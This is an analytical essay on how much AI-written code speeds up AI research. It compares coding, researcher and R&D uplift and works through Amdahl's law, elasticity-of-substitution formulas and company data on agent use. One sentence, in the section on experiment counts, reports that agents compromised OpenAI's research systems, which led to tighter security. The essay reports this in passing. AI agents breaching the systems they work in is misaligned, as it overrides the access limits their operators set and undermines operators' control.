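# How much faster AI research would go if machines did the coding and humans chose the directions

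## The research loop and the different meanings of "speedup"

Artificial intelligence research and development, or AI R&D, is the work of making AI systems more capable, cheaper to build or safer. Researchers do most of it by experiment. They change something in how a model learns, train a version with the change, and check whether it performs better. In the past two years AI systems have taken over a growing share of this work, starting with programming. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's codebase. People have kept control of the larger choices for longer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's AI can now carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but that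 people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

Suppose that trend continued until programming was almost instant, while humans still chose what to study. Published answers to how much faster AI would then improve differ a good deal, partly because "speedup" can refer to writing code, a researcher's whole job, the improvement of algorithms or AI progress overall. Coding could become much faster while overall progress sped up only a little.

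### One turn of the loop

A research team at an AI company might suspect that near-identical web pages in the training data teach a language model very little, so a model could learn as much with less computing power if the team removed the copies. The first step is choosing this idea over a dozen others. Next, the team designs a test in which they train two small models with the same computing power, one on the full data and one on the thinned data, and compare them on a fixed set of questions. Then somebody has to write the program that finds near-copies, adapt the training code and fix the bugs. The team launches the two runs and monitors them, since machines fail and training can go wrong partway. When the runs finish, the researchers plot the scores and debate whether a one-point gain is real or luck, and whether it would hold up in a model a thousand times larger. Depending on the answer,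 they scale up the test, try another filter or drop the idea, and the loop starts again.

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) divide these activities into *implementation* and *direction-setting*, which they call experiment selection. Implementation is writing, debugging, launching and monitoring the code of experiments. Direction-setting is choosing questions, selecting experiments, and deciding what the results mean and what to do next. For the team above, writing the program that finds near-copies and watching the runs are implementation, while choosing the idea, arguing over the scores and deciding to scale up are direction-setting. Skill at direction-setting is called *research taste* and is measured by how much a researcher learns per experiment. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), automating coding lets a project carry out experiments faster,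 while automating taste makes it better at choosing them and learning from them.

Some steps in the research loop include both coding and choosing directions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) places writing and debugging code in a stage called "designing experiments", although deciding which two models to compare is a choice of direction. Analysis is also mixed, because it includes both drawing a plot, which is coding, and deciding what the plot means, which is not. The finer list in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) helps separate the two. It breaks the research cycle into more than sixty tasks, splitting a task wherever AI might plausibly automate its parts at very different times. Two kinds of work are enough to start estimating a speedup, but a claim such as "half of research is implementation" depends on which tasks are counted as implementation.

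Waiting for a run to finish belongs to neither kind, because it takes computing power and calendar time but nobody's labour. In the typical month that Kokotajlo and Lifland describe, most of a company's computing power goes into one big training run, and many teams share the rest. Each team does about one small training run a week, with even smaller test runs in between to catch bugs. The best ideas move up to larger tests and eventually into the big run. While one team writes code or studies its results, the processors run another team's experiments, so they are rarely idle. A company that suddenly wrote all its code in minutes would therefore have little spare computing power.

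### Why implementation goes first

Researchers had expected this order. Participants in Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) said engineering tasks were easier to automate than idea generation, and most predicted that near-term automation would centre on coding.

The usual explanation is that code is easier to check. Developers train AI systems partly by having them attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that succeed, which requires a way to tell success from failure. Automatic tests can often check a program in seconds. Judging a research direction may take months and a very expensive training run, and even then people may disagree. Kokotajlo and Lifland add that there is already a great deal of human-written code to learn from, and that easy checking makes it easier to generate artificial training examples.

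Checkability also helps while the AI is working. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE means software engineering) explains that an agent, an AI system that carries out many-step tasks on its own, can write a set of tests and then improve its program against them until the budget runs out. Bad decisions do little lasting harm because the tests expose them. The essay reports trials of this on two very large software projects and estimates that the AI did three to twelve months of useful human work on them. On a hard AI research task, improving something that people had already optimised well, the AI made between a few days' and a bit over a week's progress. It was poor at finding good ideas and at deciding which ones deserved the time. These are one person's trials and estimates, but the gap between the two kinds of task is wide.

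Records of how people use coding agents show a similar pattern. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool and found that in a typical session people make most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it. The users come from every major occupation, so the finding is only indirect evidence about AI research. OpenAI's data do concern researchers, and they show that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text that coding agents produced there in 2026. That measure probably understates the agents' part in planning, since a decision takes fewer words than a program.

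Still, implementation is not always easy to check. Many optimisations of a full-scale training run are engineering work, yet Redwood Research notes that confirming them requires expensive experiments. Some questions of taste also have checkable answers. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. In its 2026 update, the AI Futures Project mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research that put the model Opus 5 level with human experts in research taste, again on tasks with verifiable answers. The assumption that machines do all of the implementation and none of the direction-setting is therefore a simplification, and it is already becoming less accurate.

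### Better software and bigger training runs

AI systems improve from year to year because companies train them with more computing power, or "compute", and find ways to get more out of the same amount. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the second of these *software progress* and defines it as using better algorithms or data to reduce the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If the team's thinned data let a model reach the old score with half the compute, that is a twofold efficiency gain. *Effective compute* is the compute used multiplied by the efficiency gain, so a company that adopts the twofold gain and also doubles the compute it uses for training has four times as much effective compute as before.

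The rate of software progress is very uncertain. The best guess in the Epoch AI essay is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

The two sources of progress also overlap, because some innovations help more in larger training runs. In a comparison the essay cites, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM at 10^15 arithmetic operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Such gains grow when a company scales up, even without any new discovery, yet a later analysis would count them as software progress. AI that does research faster would not speed up that part. This is a reason to treat any estimate of the progress from faster research as somewhat too high unless it allows for this effect.

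### Four speedups

Once we separate software progress from larger training runs, we can distinguish four quantities that people call a speedup. The right-hand column below shows how much they can differ within a single company.

| Quantity | What it measures | One worked case |
|---|---|---|
| Coding uplift | How many times faster coding gets done with AI than without it | 8 |
| Researcher uplift | How many times more a researcher produces with AI, over coding and all other work, with computing power unchanged | 2.8 |
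| R&D uplift | How many times faster software progress goes because of AI | 1.8 |
| Overall pace of AI progress | How many times faster capability grows, counting software progress and larger training runs together | 1.4 |

The first three values come from Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, who calculated them for Anthropic under simple assumptions from a reported eightfold rise in code per contributor. The fourth follows from a rule of thumb explained below. Each value is smaller than the one above it for a different reason. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so an eightfold gain in coding speeds up the whole job by less. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and AI that writes code does not supply it. Finally, software is only one of the two things that make AI better. Reports of "8×" and "less than 2×" may therefore both be correct for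 the same laboratory.

R&D uplift matters most for forecasts of AI progress, but it is also the hardest quantity to observe, because it compares the real world with one in which the company had no AI help. AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, calls it the AI R&D progress multiplier and defines it as the number of weeks of work without AI that would yield as much algorithmic progress as one week with it. The scenario gives its fictional leading company a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026. The weeks are calendar weeks and include the time that experiments take to run, so faster coding does little to raise the multiplier if programmers spend most of the week waiting for results.

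In the imagined week without AI, Kokotajlo and Lifland let the comparison company keep AI models as the subjects of its experiments and as a fixed part of its training process, for example to generate synthetic data. It may not use AI released after 2024 to choose, write or run experiments. Neither company may enlarge its training runs by more than about 1%. The comparison company's human staff grows along the historical trend, whatever the real company does about hiring. Otherwise, a company could raise its multiplier by dismissing people, because it would do worse without AI and the same AI would seem to help more.

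A multiplier describes relative speed, not how long that speed can last. AI 2027 gives the example of a training cost that halves every year under ordinary human research. At a multiplier of 100, it would halve every 3.65 days, but only until the researchers ran out of discoveries within reach. If ordinary human research would have reached that limit after five to ten years, the accelerated research would reach it after 18 to 37 days.

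To get from R&D uplift to the overall pace, the same scenario puts improved algorithms at about half of current AI progress. If AI speeds up only that half, and training runs go on growing as before, then an R&D uplift of *m* raises the overall pace to

1 + (*m* − 1)/2.

An uplift of 1.5 gives an overall speedup of 1.25, and an uplift of 5 gives 3. The overall speedup rises by half as much as the uplift does, so for large uplifts it is close to half of *m*. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the rule in this form.

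The weight of one half is an approximation. Growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale, is the sum of growth in training compute and growth in software efficiency, and the true weight is software's share of that sum. If both triple each year, the share is exactly one half. If software efficiency instead grows tenfold, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the share rises to 68%, and an R&D uplift of 5 yields an overall pace of 3.7 instead of 3. The two ends of Epoch AI's interval give about 2.5 and 4.1. The rule is good enough for a rough conversion, but it underestimates the overall pace if software progress is as fast as Epoch AI thinks.

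### Faster workers and more workers

For both coding uplift and researcher uplift, "three times the labour" could also mean either that each person works three times as fast or that there are three times as many people. Kwa defines a *serial* uplift of X as help equivalent to every researcher doing everything X times faster, and a *parallel* uplift of X as help equivalent to having X times as many researchers.

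A programmer who works four times as fast finishes a four-day job in one day, but four programmers usually take longer because some parts of the job have to wait for others and the four must spend time explaining things to one another. The AI Futures Model assumes that the gain in coding speed (serial uplift) is the square root of the increase in the number of coders (parallel uplift). Four times as many coders therefore double the speed, and a hundred times as many increase it tenfold. The model's median estimate for the start of 2026 was that AI gave the leading companies the equivalent of 1.8 times as many software engineers, which is the same as making their existing engineers only about 1.34 times as fast. The square root is a judgment, and the results are sensitive to it. With an exponent of 0.3 instead of 0.5, a hundred times as many coders would increase the speed only about fourfold.

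AI can supply both kinds of labour at once. The *superhuman coder*, a forecast milestone in AI 2027, does the work of the best human coder 30 times faster and runs in 30 times as many copies as the company has researchers. Under the square-root rule, those two advantages would combine to a speedup of 30 × √30, or roughly 160. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who wrote before the rule existed, estimated "about 100x" for the coding part of the work. They reasoned that the speedup must be at least 30 by definition, and larger because of the extra copies and higher skill. The two estimates are fairly close, given how rough both are.

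### An example laboratory

The team with the duplicate web pages works at a hypothetical laboratory, whose numbers are round to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

Before AI, researchers at the laboratory spend half their time on implementation and half on direction-setting. Kwa also uses an even split between coding and everything else, which is roughly the median of what people find reasonable when asked, but stresses that the true share is quite uncertain. AI agents then take over implementation and do it 100 times faster, in the serial sense. In a 40-hour week, the 20 hours a researcher used to spend writing, debugging and watching code shrink to 12 minutes, while the other 20 hours stay the same. Humans still pick every question, select every experiment and interpret every result, with no help from AI and no improvement in their taste.

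Experiment compute is fixed. It is the computing power available for research experiments, as opposed to serving users or the main training run. Preparing the comparison of the two small models may take only twelve minutes of coding, but if the runs took three days on the team's share of the machines before, they still take three days.

Two of these assumptions have opposite effects on the laboratory's speed. The first is that the coding system gives no help with choosing experiments. A real system this strong would help at least a little, so this assumption makes the laboratory slower than a real one would be. The second makes it faster, because the example ignores the computing power the agents need, which the definition of the superhuman coder sets at up to 5% of the company's total. The laboratory also does not have a *superhuman AI researcher*, AI 2027's name for AI that matches the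 best humans at direction-setting too, which would remove the human half of the week. The example assumes a coding uplift of 100, and the other three speedups have to be worked out.

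## Measuring how much of research is implementation

The even split between implementation and direction-setting at the example laboratory is an assumption. A real laboratory would have to measure its own split, and it could put implementation's share of the same week of work anywhere from a tenth to three quarters, depending on what it counts and which tasks it calls implementation.

### Hours, calendar time or cost

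In one researcher's week of work on the duplicate web pages, writing, debugging and watching code takes 20 hours, or two and a half working days. Choosing the idea, planning the comparison and interpreting the scores takes another two and a half. The training runs take three days. Suppose the researcher does nothing else while they run, and that the week costs the laboratory $10,000 for the researcher and $40,000 for the processors.

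| What the laboratory counts | Implementation | Direction-setting | Running the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 50% | 50% | not counted |
| Calendar time | 31% | 31% | 38% |
| Cost | 10% | 10% | 80% |

Calendar time is the natural measure of how long it takes to test one idea. It is less useful for a whole laboratory, because researchers usually start on another idea while an experiment runs. The three days of waiting delay the first result but don't take up three days of anyone's work.

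Measuring implementation by cost has a different problem, because its share changes with prices. If processors became half as expensive, implementation would rise from 10% to 17% of the laboratory's spending, even though research was done the same way. The share also depends on wages. If the people who choose directions earn twice as much per hour as the people who write code, implementation that takes half of the hours accounts for only a third of the payroll.

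Working hours are the right measure for researcher uplift, which holds computing power fixed. The limit from computing power needs a separate calculation, so including waiting time in the share would count that limit twice.

Chan and colleagues propose that companies track how researchers spend their time, how the company distributes its compute, and how much of its R&D spending goes to capital. They rate the time records as somewhat more work to collect than the other two, and suggest that outside organisations build time-tracking software.

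### Sorting the work

A time record is only useful if its categories are fine enough. The US government's O\*NET database, which economists often use to study automation, describes about 1,000 occupations by their tasks. The first task it lists for computer and information research scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which could describe almost anything a laboratory does. Epoch AI's researchers Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho therefore wrote their own list of tasks for AI research in June 2026. According to Envisioning's short explainer, *O\*NET for AI R&D*, they also objected to forecasting automation from quantities such as effective compute, which are easy to measure but don't describe the work.

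Epoch AI's list has six phases. The table sorts them for the example laboratory, with invented hours that add up to the 40-hour week.

| Phase | What it covers | Implementation hours | Direction-setting hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | 0 | 3 |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | 2 | 4 |
| Build | Code and datasets | 12 | 0 |
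| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models | 4 | 0 |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | 2 | 7 |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | 0 | 6 |

Deciding and building are easy to classify, though even building includes some choices of direction, such as which data to collect. Design is mixed, because coming up with a research idea sets direction but an engineering specification is mostly the first draft of a program. Analysis divides, as before, into two hours of plotting and seven of interpretation.

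Running experiments is mostly implementation, but a researcher who abandons an idea because a run is going badly is choosing a direction. Maintaining hardware and serving models are also hard to classify, because much of that work supports the whole company rather than a particular experiment.

Communication doesn't fit either kind well. An AI system could write a status update, but faster programming wouldn't shorten a meeting about what to try next. The table counts all six hours as direction-setting, which is the cautious choice because it leaves those hours with the humans.

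The share depends heavily on these decisions. If the laboratory counted only building and running as implementation, the share would be 40% (16 of 40 hours). If it also counted design and analysis, the share would be 78%. Anyone who quotes the 78% figure is assuming that AI can think of the ideas and interpret the results, which is most of what the example laboratory reserves for humans.

### OpenAI's counts of agent work

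In its September 2026 account of its own research staff, OpenAI used Epoch AI's list to sort the tokens (the small pieces of text a language model produces) that coding agents had generated for researchers. In January, most of these tokens went into research and infrastructure code. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs.

The minimal share for high-level planning, mentioned earlier, is a share of tokens, which can differ greatly from a share of hours. Suppose agents produce 500,000 tokens to do three hours of human programming, but only 10,000 to do three hours of planning. If a researcher handed over three hours of each, planning would be half the hours but only about 2% of the tokens. The token counts do show which work agents were taking on, and the growth in technical help fits with falling attendance at the company's office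 hours, where teams helped researchers with broken experiments. One team stopped holding them. This saved time for the colleagues who used to answer the questions, which a survey of the researchers who asked them would miss.

OpenAI also measured how long the agents ran. Before June 2026, they ran for fewer total hours than the research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes this as more than three days of research output per day of human work, but the figure measures running time, not output. An agent might finish in ten minutes what takes a person two hours, or spend eight hours on something nobody uses. The figure therefore doesn't show that AI does 76% of the research, even though agents account for 3.1 of every 4.1 workdays.

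Use also varied widely around the average. In mid-August, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, the median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. This broad group probably does more implementation than the scientists who choose the experiments.

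Both measures soon went out of date. OpenAI published a second account, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, in November 2026. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the October figures as 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day and $2,400 of daily use for the median researcher. More than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at the busiest point of an average day. Udinmwen's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half…* (2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. A rise from $600 to $2,400 in about two months is two doublings, which agrees with Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

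### What the success rates measure

OpenAI also estimated the agents' success rates, since running time and spending don't show whether an agent finished the job. It grouped tasks by how long they would take a person.

| Time a person would need | Success without human help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents were succeeding more often on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models, so it is too early to treat all implementation as equally automated.

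A success rate of 46% saves less labour than it might seem to. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and that briefing an agent and checking its work takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task by hand. The average time is then

0.5 + 0.54 × 3 ≈ 2.1 hours,

a speedup of 1.4. At a success rate of 79% the speedup would be 2.7, and at 25% it would be 1.1. In practice researchers can often rescue a failing attempt with a correction or two, which makes these figures somewhat pessimistic. OpenAI reported in September that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. That statistic includes successes with help, so it can't be compared directly with the rates in the table, which leave them out.

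For the September success rates, an AI agent classified the researchers' sessions, estimating how long each task would have taken a person and whether the attempt had succeeded. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was classified as uncertain, as well as any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Leaving out the uncertain sessions could skew the rates considerably. If the classifier could determine the outcome of 60 tasks out of every 100, and half of those 60 succeeded, the success rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. It would probably be below half, since tasks with clear outcomes are usually easy to check, and agents do best on those.

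A harder problem is that researchers choose what to delegate, and their choices change. The Rundown AI notes that the rise from 23% to 46% could come partly from better models and partly from better choices about what to hand over. The two activities with known success rates show how large the second effect could be. If researchers delegated only these two, and agents stayed at 79% on monitoring and 25% on serving code, then increasing monitoring from 10% to 60% of the delegated work would raise the overall success rate from 30% to 57%. That is a gain of 27 points, more than OpenAI's actual gain of 23, without any change in the agents. The example is extreme, but monitoring was one of the categories that grew during 2026.

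Delegation can also push the rate down. As researchers come to trust the agents, they hand over harder work, and two tasks that would each take a person three hours can differ greatly in difficulty. OpenAI said in September that its staff were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. The net bias could be in either direction. It would be cleaner to test the March and October models on the same tasks, or to reweight the October results to match the March mix.

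The 46% figure covers only the two-to-four-hour research tasks that researchers delegated to agents, so it isn't the share of all such tasks that agents can do. If researchers delegated 60% of these tasks, for example, agents would be completing 28% of the total without help, and we wouldn't know whether they could have done the 40% that researchers kept for themselves.

### More code without many more experiments

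If coding were the main constraint on research, faster coding should produce more experiments. In September, OpenAI reported that the number of experiments per active experimenter was at its highest since tracking began in January 2025. It also reported that its available compute had grown significantly, so the increase can't all be attributed to coding agents.

Grendel1209 (2026) observes in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, that experiments per researcher had nearly levelled out in the November data, even though researchers' use of coding agents had risen about 900% since July. Lines of code per contributor had also risen sharply. Taken at face value, the code figures would imply an eightfold gain in productivity, which the commenter doubts.

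The gap has several possible explanations. Experiments may have become larger or better prepared, in which case counting them misses some of the gain. Compute may have run short. OpenAI also tightened security on its research systems after agents compromised them in July, and compute for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) fell sharply while teams rearranged their work. The additional code may also have had little value. Whatever the reasons, the amount of code is a poor guide to how much implementation the research needed.

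OpenAI's interviews with researchers concern the design side of research. According to The Rundown AI, the interviewees criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". They said humans came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last. AI was therefore already helping with some of the design work by late 2026, and counting that help as faster coding would overstate how much of research is implementation.

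### How automation shrinks its own share

The most common error in these estimates is to measure coding's share of research time after automation and use it as the share before. Suppose coding takes 20 hours of a 40-hour project and then becomes ten times faster. The project now takes 22 hours, and coding takes 2 of them, or about 9%. If the researchers keep working 40 hours a week, they fit in more projects, but coding still takes about 9% of their time.

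Amdahl's law, the general rule for speeding up one part of a job, requires that part's share of the total time before the speedup. The 9% for coding in those time sheets is its share afterward. Using 9% would imply that making coding ten times faster saves about 8% of the time and speeds up the work by a factor of 1.09. The project actually went from 40 hours to 22, a factor of 1.82.

The 9% does measure how much time automating coding could still save. If coding became instant, the project would take 20 hours instead of 22, which is 9% less. A laboratory can therefore have benefited greatly from automated coding and still have little more to gain from it.

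This error is easy to make in 2026, because the leading laboratories no longer have many researchers who work without AI. OpenAI's November account includes where researchers allocate their time, and any such record from a company whose agents already write much of the code describes the week after automation. The share can be converted back if the coding uplift is known. With *a* for the share of hours after automation and *u* for the uplift, the share before was

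*ua* / (*ua* + 1 − *a*).

The formula multiplies each remaining hour of coding by *u* to get the hours the same work used to take. For *a* = 9% and *u* = 10, it recovers the original share of one half. The remaining hours have to include the new work of instructing agents and checking their code. If the 2 hours in the example left out an hour of checking, the true uplift would be 20/3, or about 7.

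At very high uplifts, small errors in reported time change the conversion's result substantially. In the example laboratory, where coding is 100 times faster, implementation falls to about 1% of working time, or 24 minutes in a 40-hour week. If researchers reported 48 minutes instead, the formula would put the original share at 67%, and if they reported 12 minutes, at 33%. Few people can recall their week that precisely, so a rough time record from before the agents arrived is more useful than a careful one from afterwards.

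The formula also assumes that researchers want the same amount of code per project as before. When code takes less time to write, they will probably want more, such as additional tests or better displays of the results. If they wrote three times as much code per project at ten times the speed, coding would take 6 hours out of 26, or 23%, and the formula would wrongly put the original share at 75%. Most of the extra code would not have been worth writing by hand, so it shouldn't count toward the original share.

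Instead of using time sheets, one can ask researchers what they would give up. OpenAI asked 101 people such a question for its November account. The Rundown AI reports that the median answer was that three months with the most advanced agents would be worth losing 40% of the team. Taken literally, this means the remaining 60%, with agents, would get at least as much done as the full team without them, so the agents save at least 40% of the team's labour. If all the saving came from implementation, implementation must have been at least 40% of the work before, which is compatible with the even split. But the respondents may have imagined losing their least productive colleagues, and a team can manage for three months without people it would badly miss after a year.

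## Combining a fast part of research with a slow part

Researchers at the example laboratory spend half of a 40-hour week on implementation before AI, and agents then do that work 100 times faster. How much more a researcher gets done depends on whether quickly written code can make up for some of the human work that is still slow. Researcher uplift is just under 2 if it can't, and might be 3, 5 or even 10 if it can.

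### Amdahl's law

Suppose every project needs as much code and thought as before. A project that used to take 40 hours now takes 20 hours of direction-setting and 12 minutes of implementation, or 20.2 hours in total. Dividing 40 by 20.2 gives an uplift of 1.98.

More generally, let *f* be the share of the original time that speeds up and *s* the factor by which it speeds up. The unchanged part still takes 1 − *f* of the original time and the faster part takes *f*/*s*, so

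speedup = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

This is Amdahl's law. As *s* grows, *f*/*s* shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1/(1 − *f*), which for the laboratory is 2. Most of the gain comes early. A coding uplift of 10 already gives a speedup of 1.82, while going from 100 to 1,000 only raises it from 1.98 to 1.998. At uplifts that high, the speedup depends much more on *f* than on *s*. Implementation's share of the laboratory's week ranged from 40% to 78%, depending on which tasks count as implementation, and at a coding uplift of 100 those two shares give speedups of 1.7 and 4.4.

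The law is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM who was arguing against machines built from many processors. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40% of the instructions computers executed were "housekeeping" for the data, which apparently had to run in sequence. Special-purpose design might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. Even unlimited parallel processing would therefore make a computer only five to seven times as fast. The paper contains no equations, and the formula came later.

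Anthropic reports running into the same limit. As its staff produced more code, human review became a bottleneck, and employees now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. The company has since started using an automated reviewer to check every proposed change, which moves some of the review from the slow part of the work to the fast part. The share *f* can therefore grow over time, although Amdahl's law treats it as fixed.

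### Gustafson's reply

Amdahl's law also assumes a fixed amount of work. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that people rarely keep a problem the same size when they get a faster computer. At Sandia National Laboratories, three physical simulations with between 0.4% and 0.8% sequential work ran on a machine with 1,024 processors. Amdahl's law predicts speedups of roughly 110 to 200 for them. Gustafson reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021, which were possible because the users had made the problems bigger by choosing finer grids or more time steps. The programs ran for about as long as before, and the sequential part hardly grew.

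Researchers at the example laboratory could do the same. If they kept coding for 20 hours a week and setting directions for the other 20, they would produce code that used to take 2,000 hours. Gustafson's method counts this as 2,020 hours of work in a 40-hour week, a speedup of 50.5.

Shi (1996) found in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* that the two laws are mathematically identical. Gustafson's law uses the sequential share of time on the fast machine, while Amdahl's uses the share on the slow one. In this example, coding takes half of the laboratory's week after automation, but at the old speed the same coding would have taken 2,000 of 2,020 hours, or 99%. Entering 99% in Amdahl's law as the share sped up gives a speedup of 50.5 again.

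The disagreement is about how much the extra work is worth. *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988) pointed out that doing more work is different from solving a bigger problem. For example, if the work grows with the cube of the problem's size, 1,000 times the work solves a problem only 10 times as large. Likewise, writing 100 times as much code with no more thought behind it doesn't produce 50 times as much research. But the extra code is probably worth something, and Amdahl's law doesn't count it.

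### A formula for the cases in between

The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how well more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. If coding becomes *g* times faster and nothing else changes, researchers who divide their time optimally will raise the ratio of code to other work by a factor of *g*^σ. At the laboratory, *g* is 100. If σ = 0, the ratio doesn't change; if σ = 0.5, researchers write 10 times as much code for each hour of direction-setting; and if σ = 1, they write 100 times as much.

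Kwa uses this to calculate researcher uplift, *U*, from the coding uplift *g* and the share of time spent on coding before AI, β:

*U* = [β*g*^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)).

The formula comes from a production function, an equation for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. If code output rises by a factor *c* and other work by a factor *d*, research output rises by

[β*c*^ρ + (1 − β)*d*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

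This is a kind of average of *c* and *d*, and a lower σ pulls it closer to the smaller of the two. Researchers divide a fixed number of hours between coding and other work to make the average as large as possible. With σ = 0.5, the best split at the laboratory is 3.6 hours of coding and 36.4 hours of other work. Code output is then 18 times what it was, and output from other work is 1.8 times what it was. When the original split is even, the average for this σ is the harmonic mean, 3.3.

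When σ is 0, both exponents in Kwa's formula are −1, and it becomes Amdahl's law with β in place of *f*. At σ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, but its value approaches *g*^β as σ approaches 1. (When σ is near 1, *g*^(σ−1) is about 1 + (σ − 1) ln *g*, which makes ln *U* about β ln *g*.) Economists call the σ = 1 case Cobb-Douglas and the general version CES (constant elasticity of substitution).

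| Elasticity σ | Researcher uplift at a coding uplift of 100 | Ceiling as coding becomes free |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl) | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 4.8 | about 10 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 10 | none |

For any σ below 1, the coding term approaches zero as *g* grows, leaving a ceiling of (1 − β)^(−1/(1−σ)). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) derives the same expression for a model in which AI takes over a growing share of research tasks.

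The higher ceilings can be approached only with very large coding speedups. With σ = 0, a coding uplift of 9 gets 90% of the way to the ceiling, but with σ = 0.7, reaching an uplift of 9 would take coding about 70,000 times faster than before. A forecast of "up to tenfold" for near-free coding therefore describes a speedup well beyond the example laboratory's, which is less than half as large.

### What extra code can replace

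Extra code can sometimes substitute for good judgment by making it easy to try many options. The team with the duplicate web pages might once have argued over how similar two pages must be before one is removed. Now it can write thirty versions of the filter and compare them.

Suppose one researcher picks ideas that work one time in three and another picks ideas that work one time in twelve. The second can find as many working ideas by testing four times as many. That is worthwhile if a program can score the results. If somebody has to spend 2 hours judging each one, the first researcher needs 6 hours of judgment per working idea and the second needs 24, and fast coding doesn't reduce that time. Each test also uses experiment compute, which Kwa's formula leaves out.

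*Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes tools that use AI to write and test many versions of a computer-systems algorithm. It notes that humans often stop after a breakthrough, while the tools keep testing variations and accumulate small gains. On one problem, a tool called OpenEvolve beat the best existing algorithm this way. On another, the AI's imperfect solutions gave the human researchers an insight that led them to a better design of their own. But the tools worked best with clear specifications and well-defined goals, which people had to supply.

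Trying many methods finds whatever scores best on a chosen test, but it doesn't reveal whether the test is a poor one. An experiment at Anthropic illustrates both points. It tested whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and each method was scored by how much of the gap it closed between the weak supervisor and a properly trained strong model. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A group of agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed the experiments as well as coding them, so they did more than speed up implementation. But humans had chosen the problem and the scoring rule, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

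Tadepalli finds it implausible that enough low-skilled researchers could always replace a highly skilled one, as the standard economic model of research implies. In that model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The objection seems right for the idea behind GPT, but less clearly right for the hundreds of smaller improvements that followed. Anthropic argues that ideas on the scale of the Transformer come years apart, and that most progress in between consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, trying many options can replace a good deal of ordinary research taste, even if it can't replace the rarest kind.

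### The "novelty bottleneck"

A more pessimistic view is that human effort will keep growing with the size of a project, however good the agents become. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, divides a project into *E* small decisions. A fraction ν of them are novel, meaning that the agent can't predict what the person wants and the person has to specify it. The person also checks the agent's output, corrects errors and breaks the project into pieces. If each of these costs a fixed amount of effort per decision (*c*v, *c*c and *c*d), total human effort is

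*H* = (ν + *c*v + *c*c + *c*d) × *E*.

A better agent makes the bracket smaller, but a project twice as large still takes twice the human effort. In Liang's simulations with 30% novel decisions, a more reliable agent that caught most of its own mistakes cut human effort per decision from 0.84 to 0.36, but total effort still grew in proportion to the project. Liang concedes that this mostly follows from the assumptions, which make every term proportional to *E*. Less obviously, human effort stays proportional until all four terms reach zero, and then it drops abruptly to a fixed amount.

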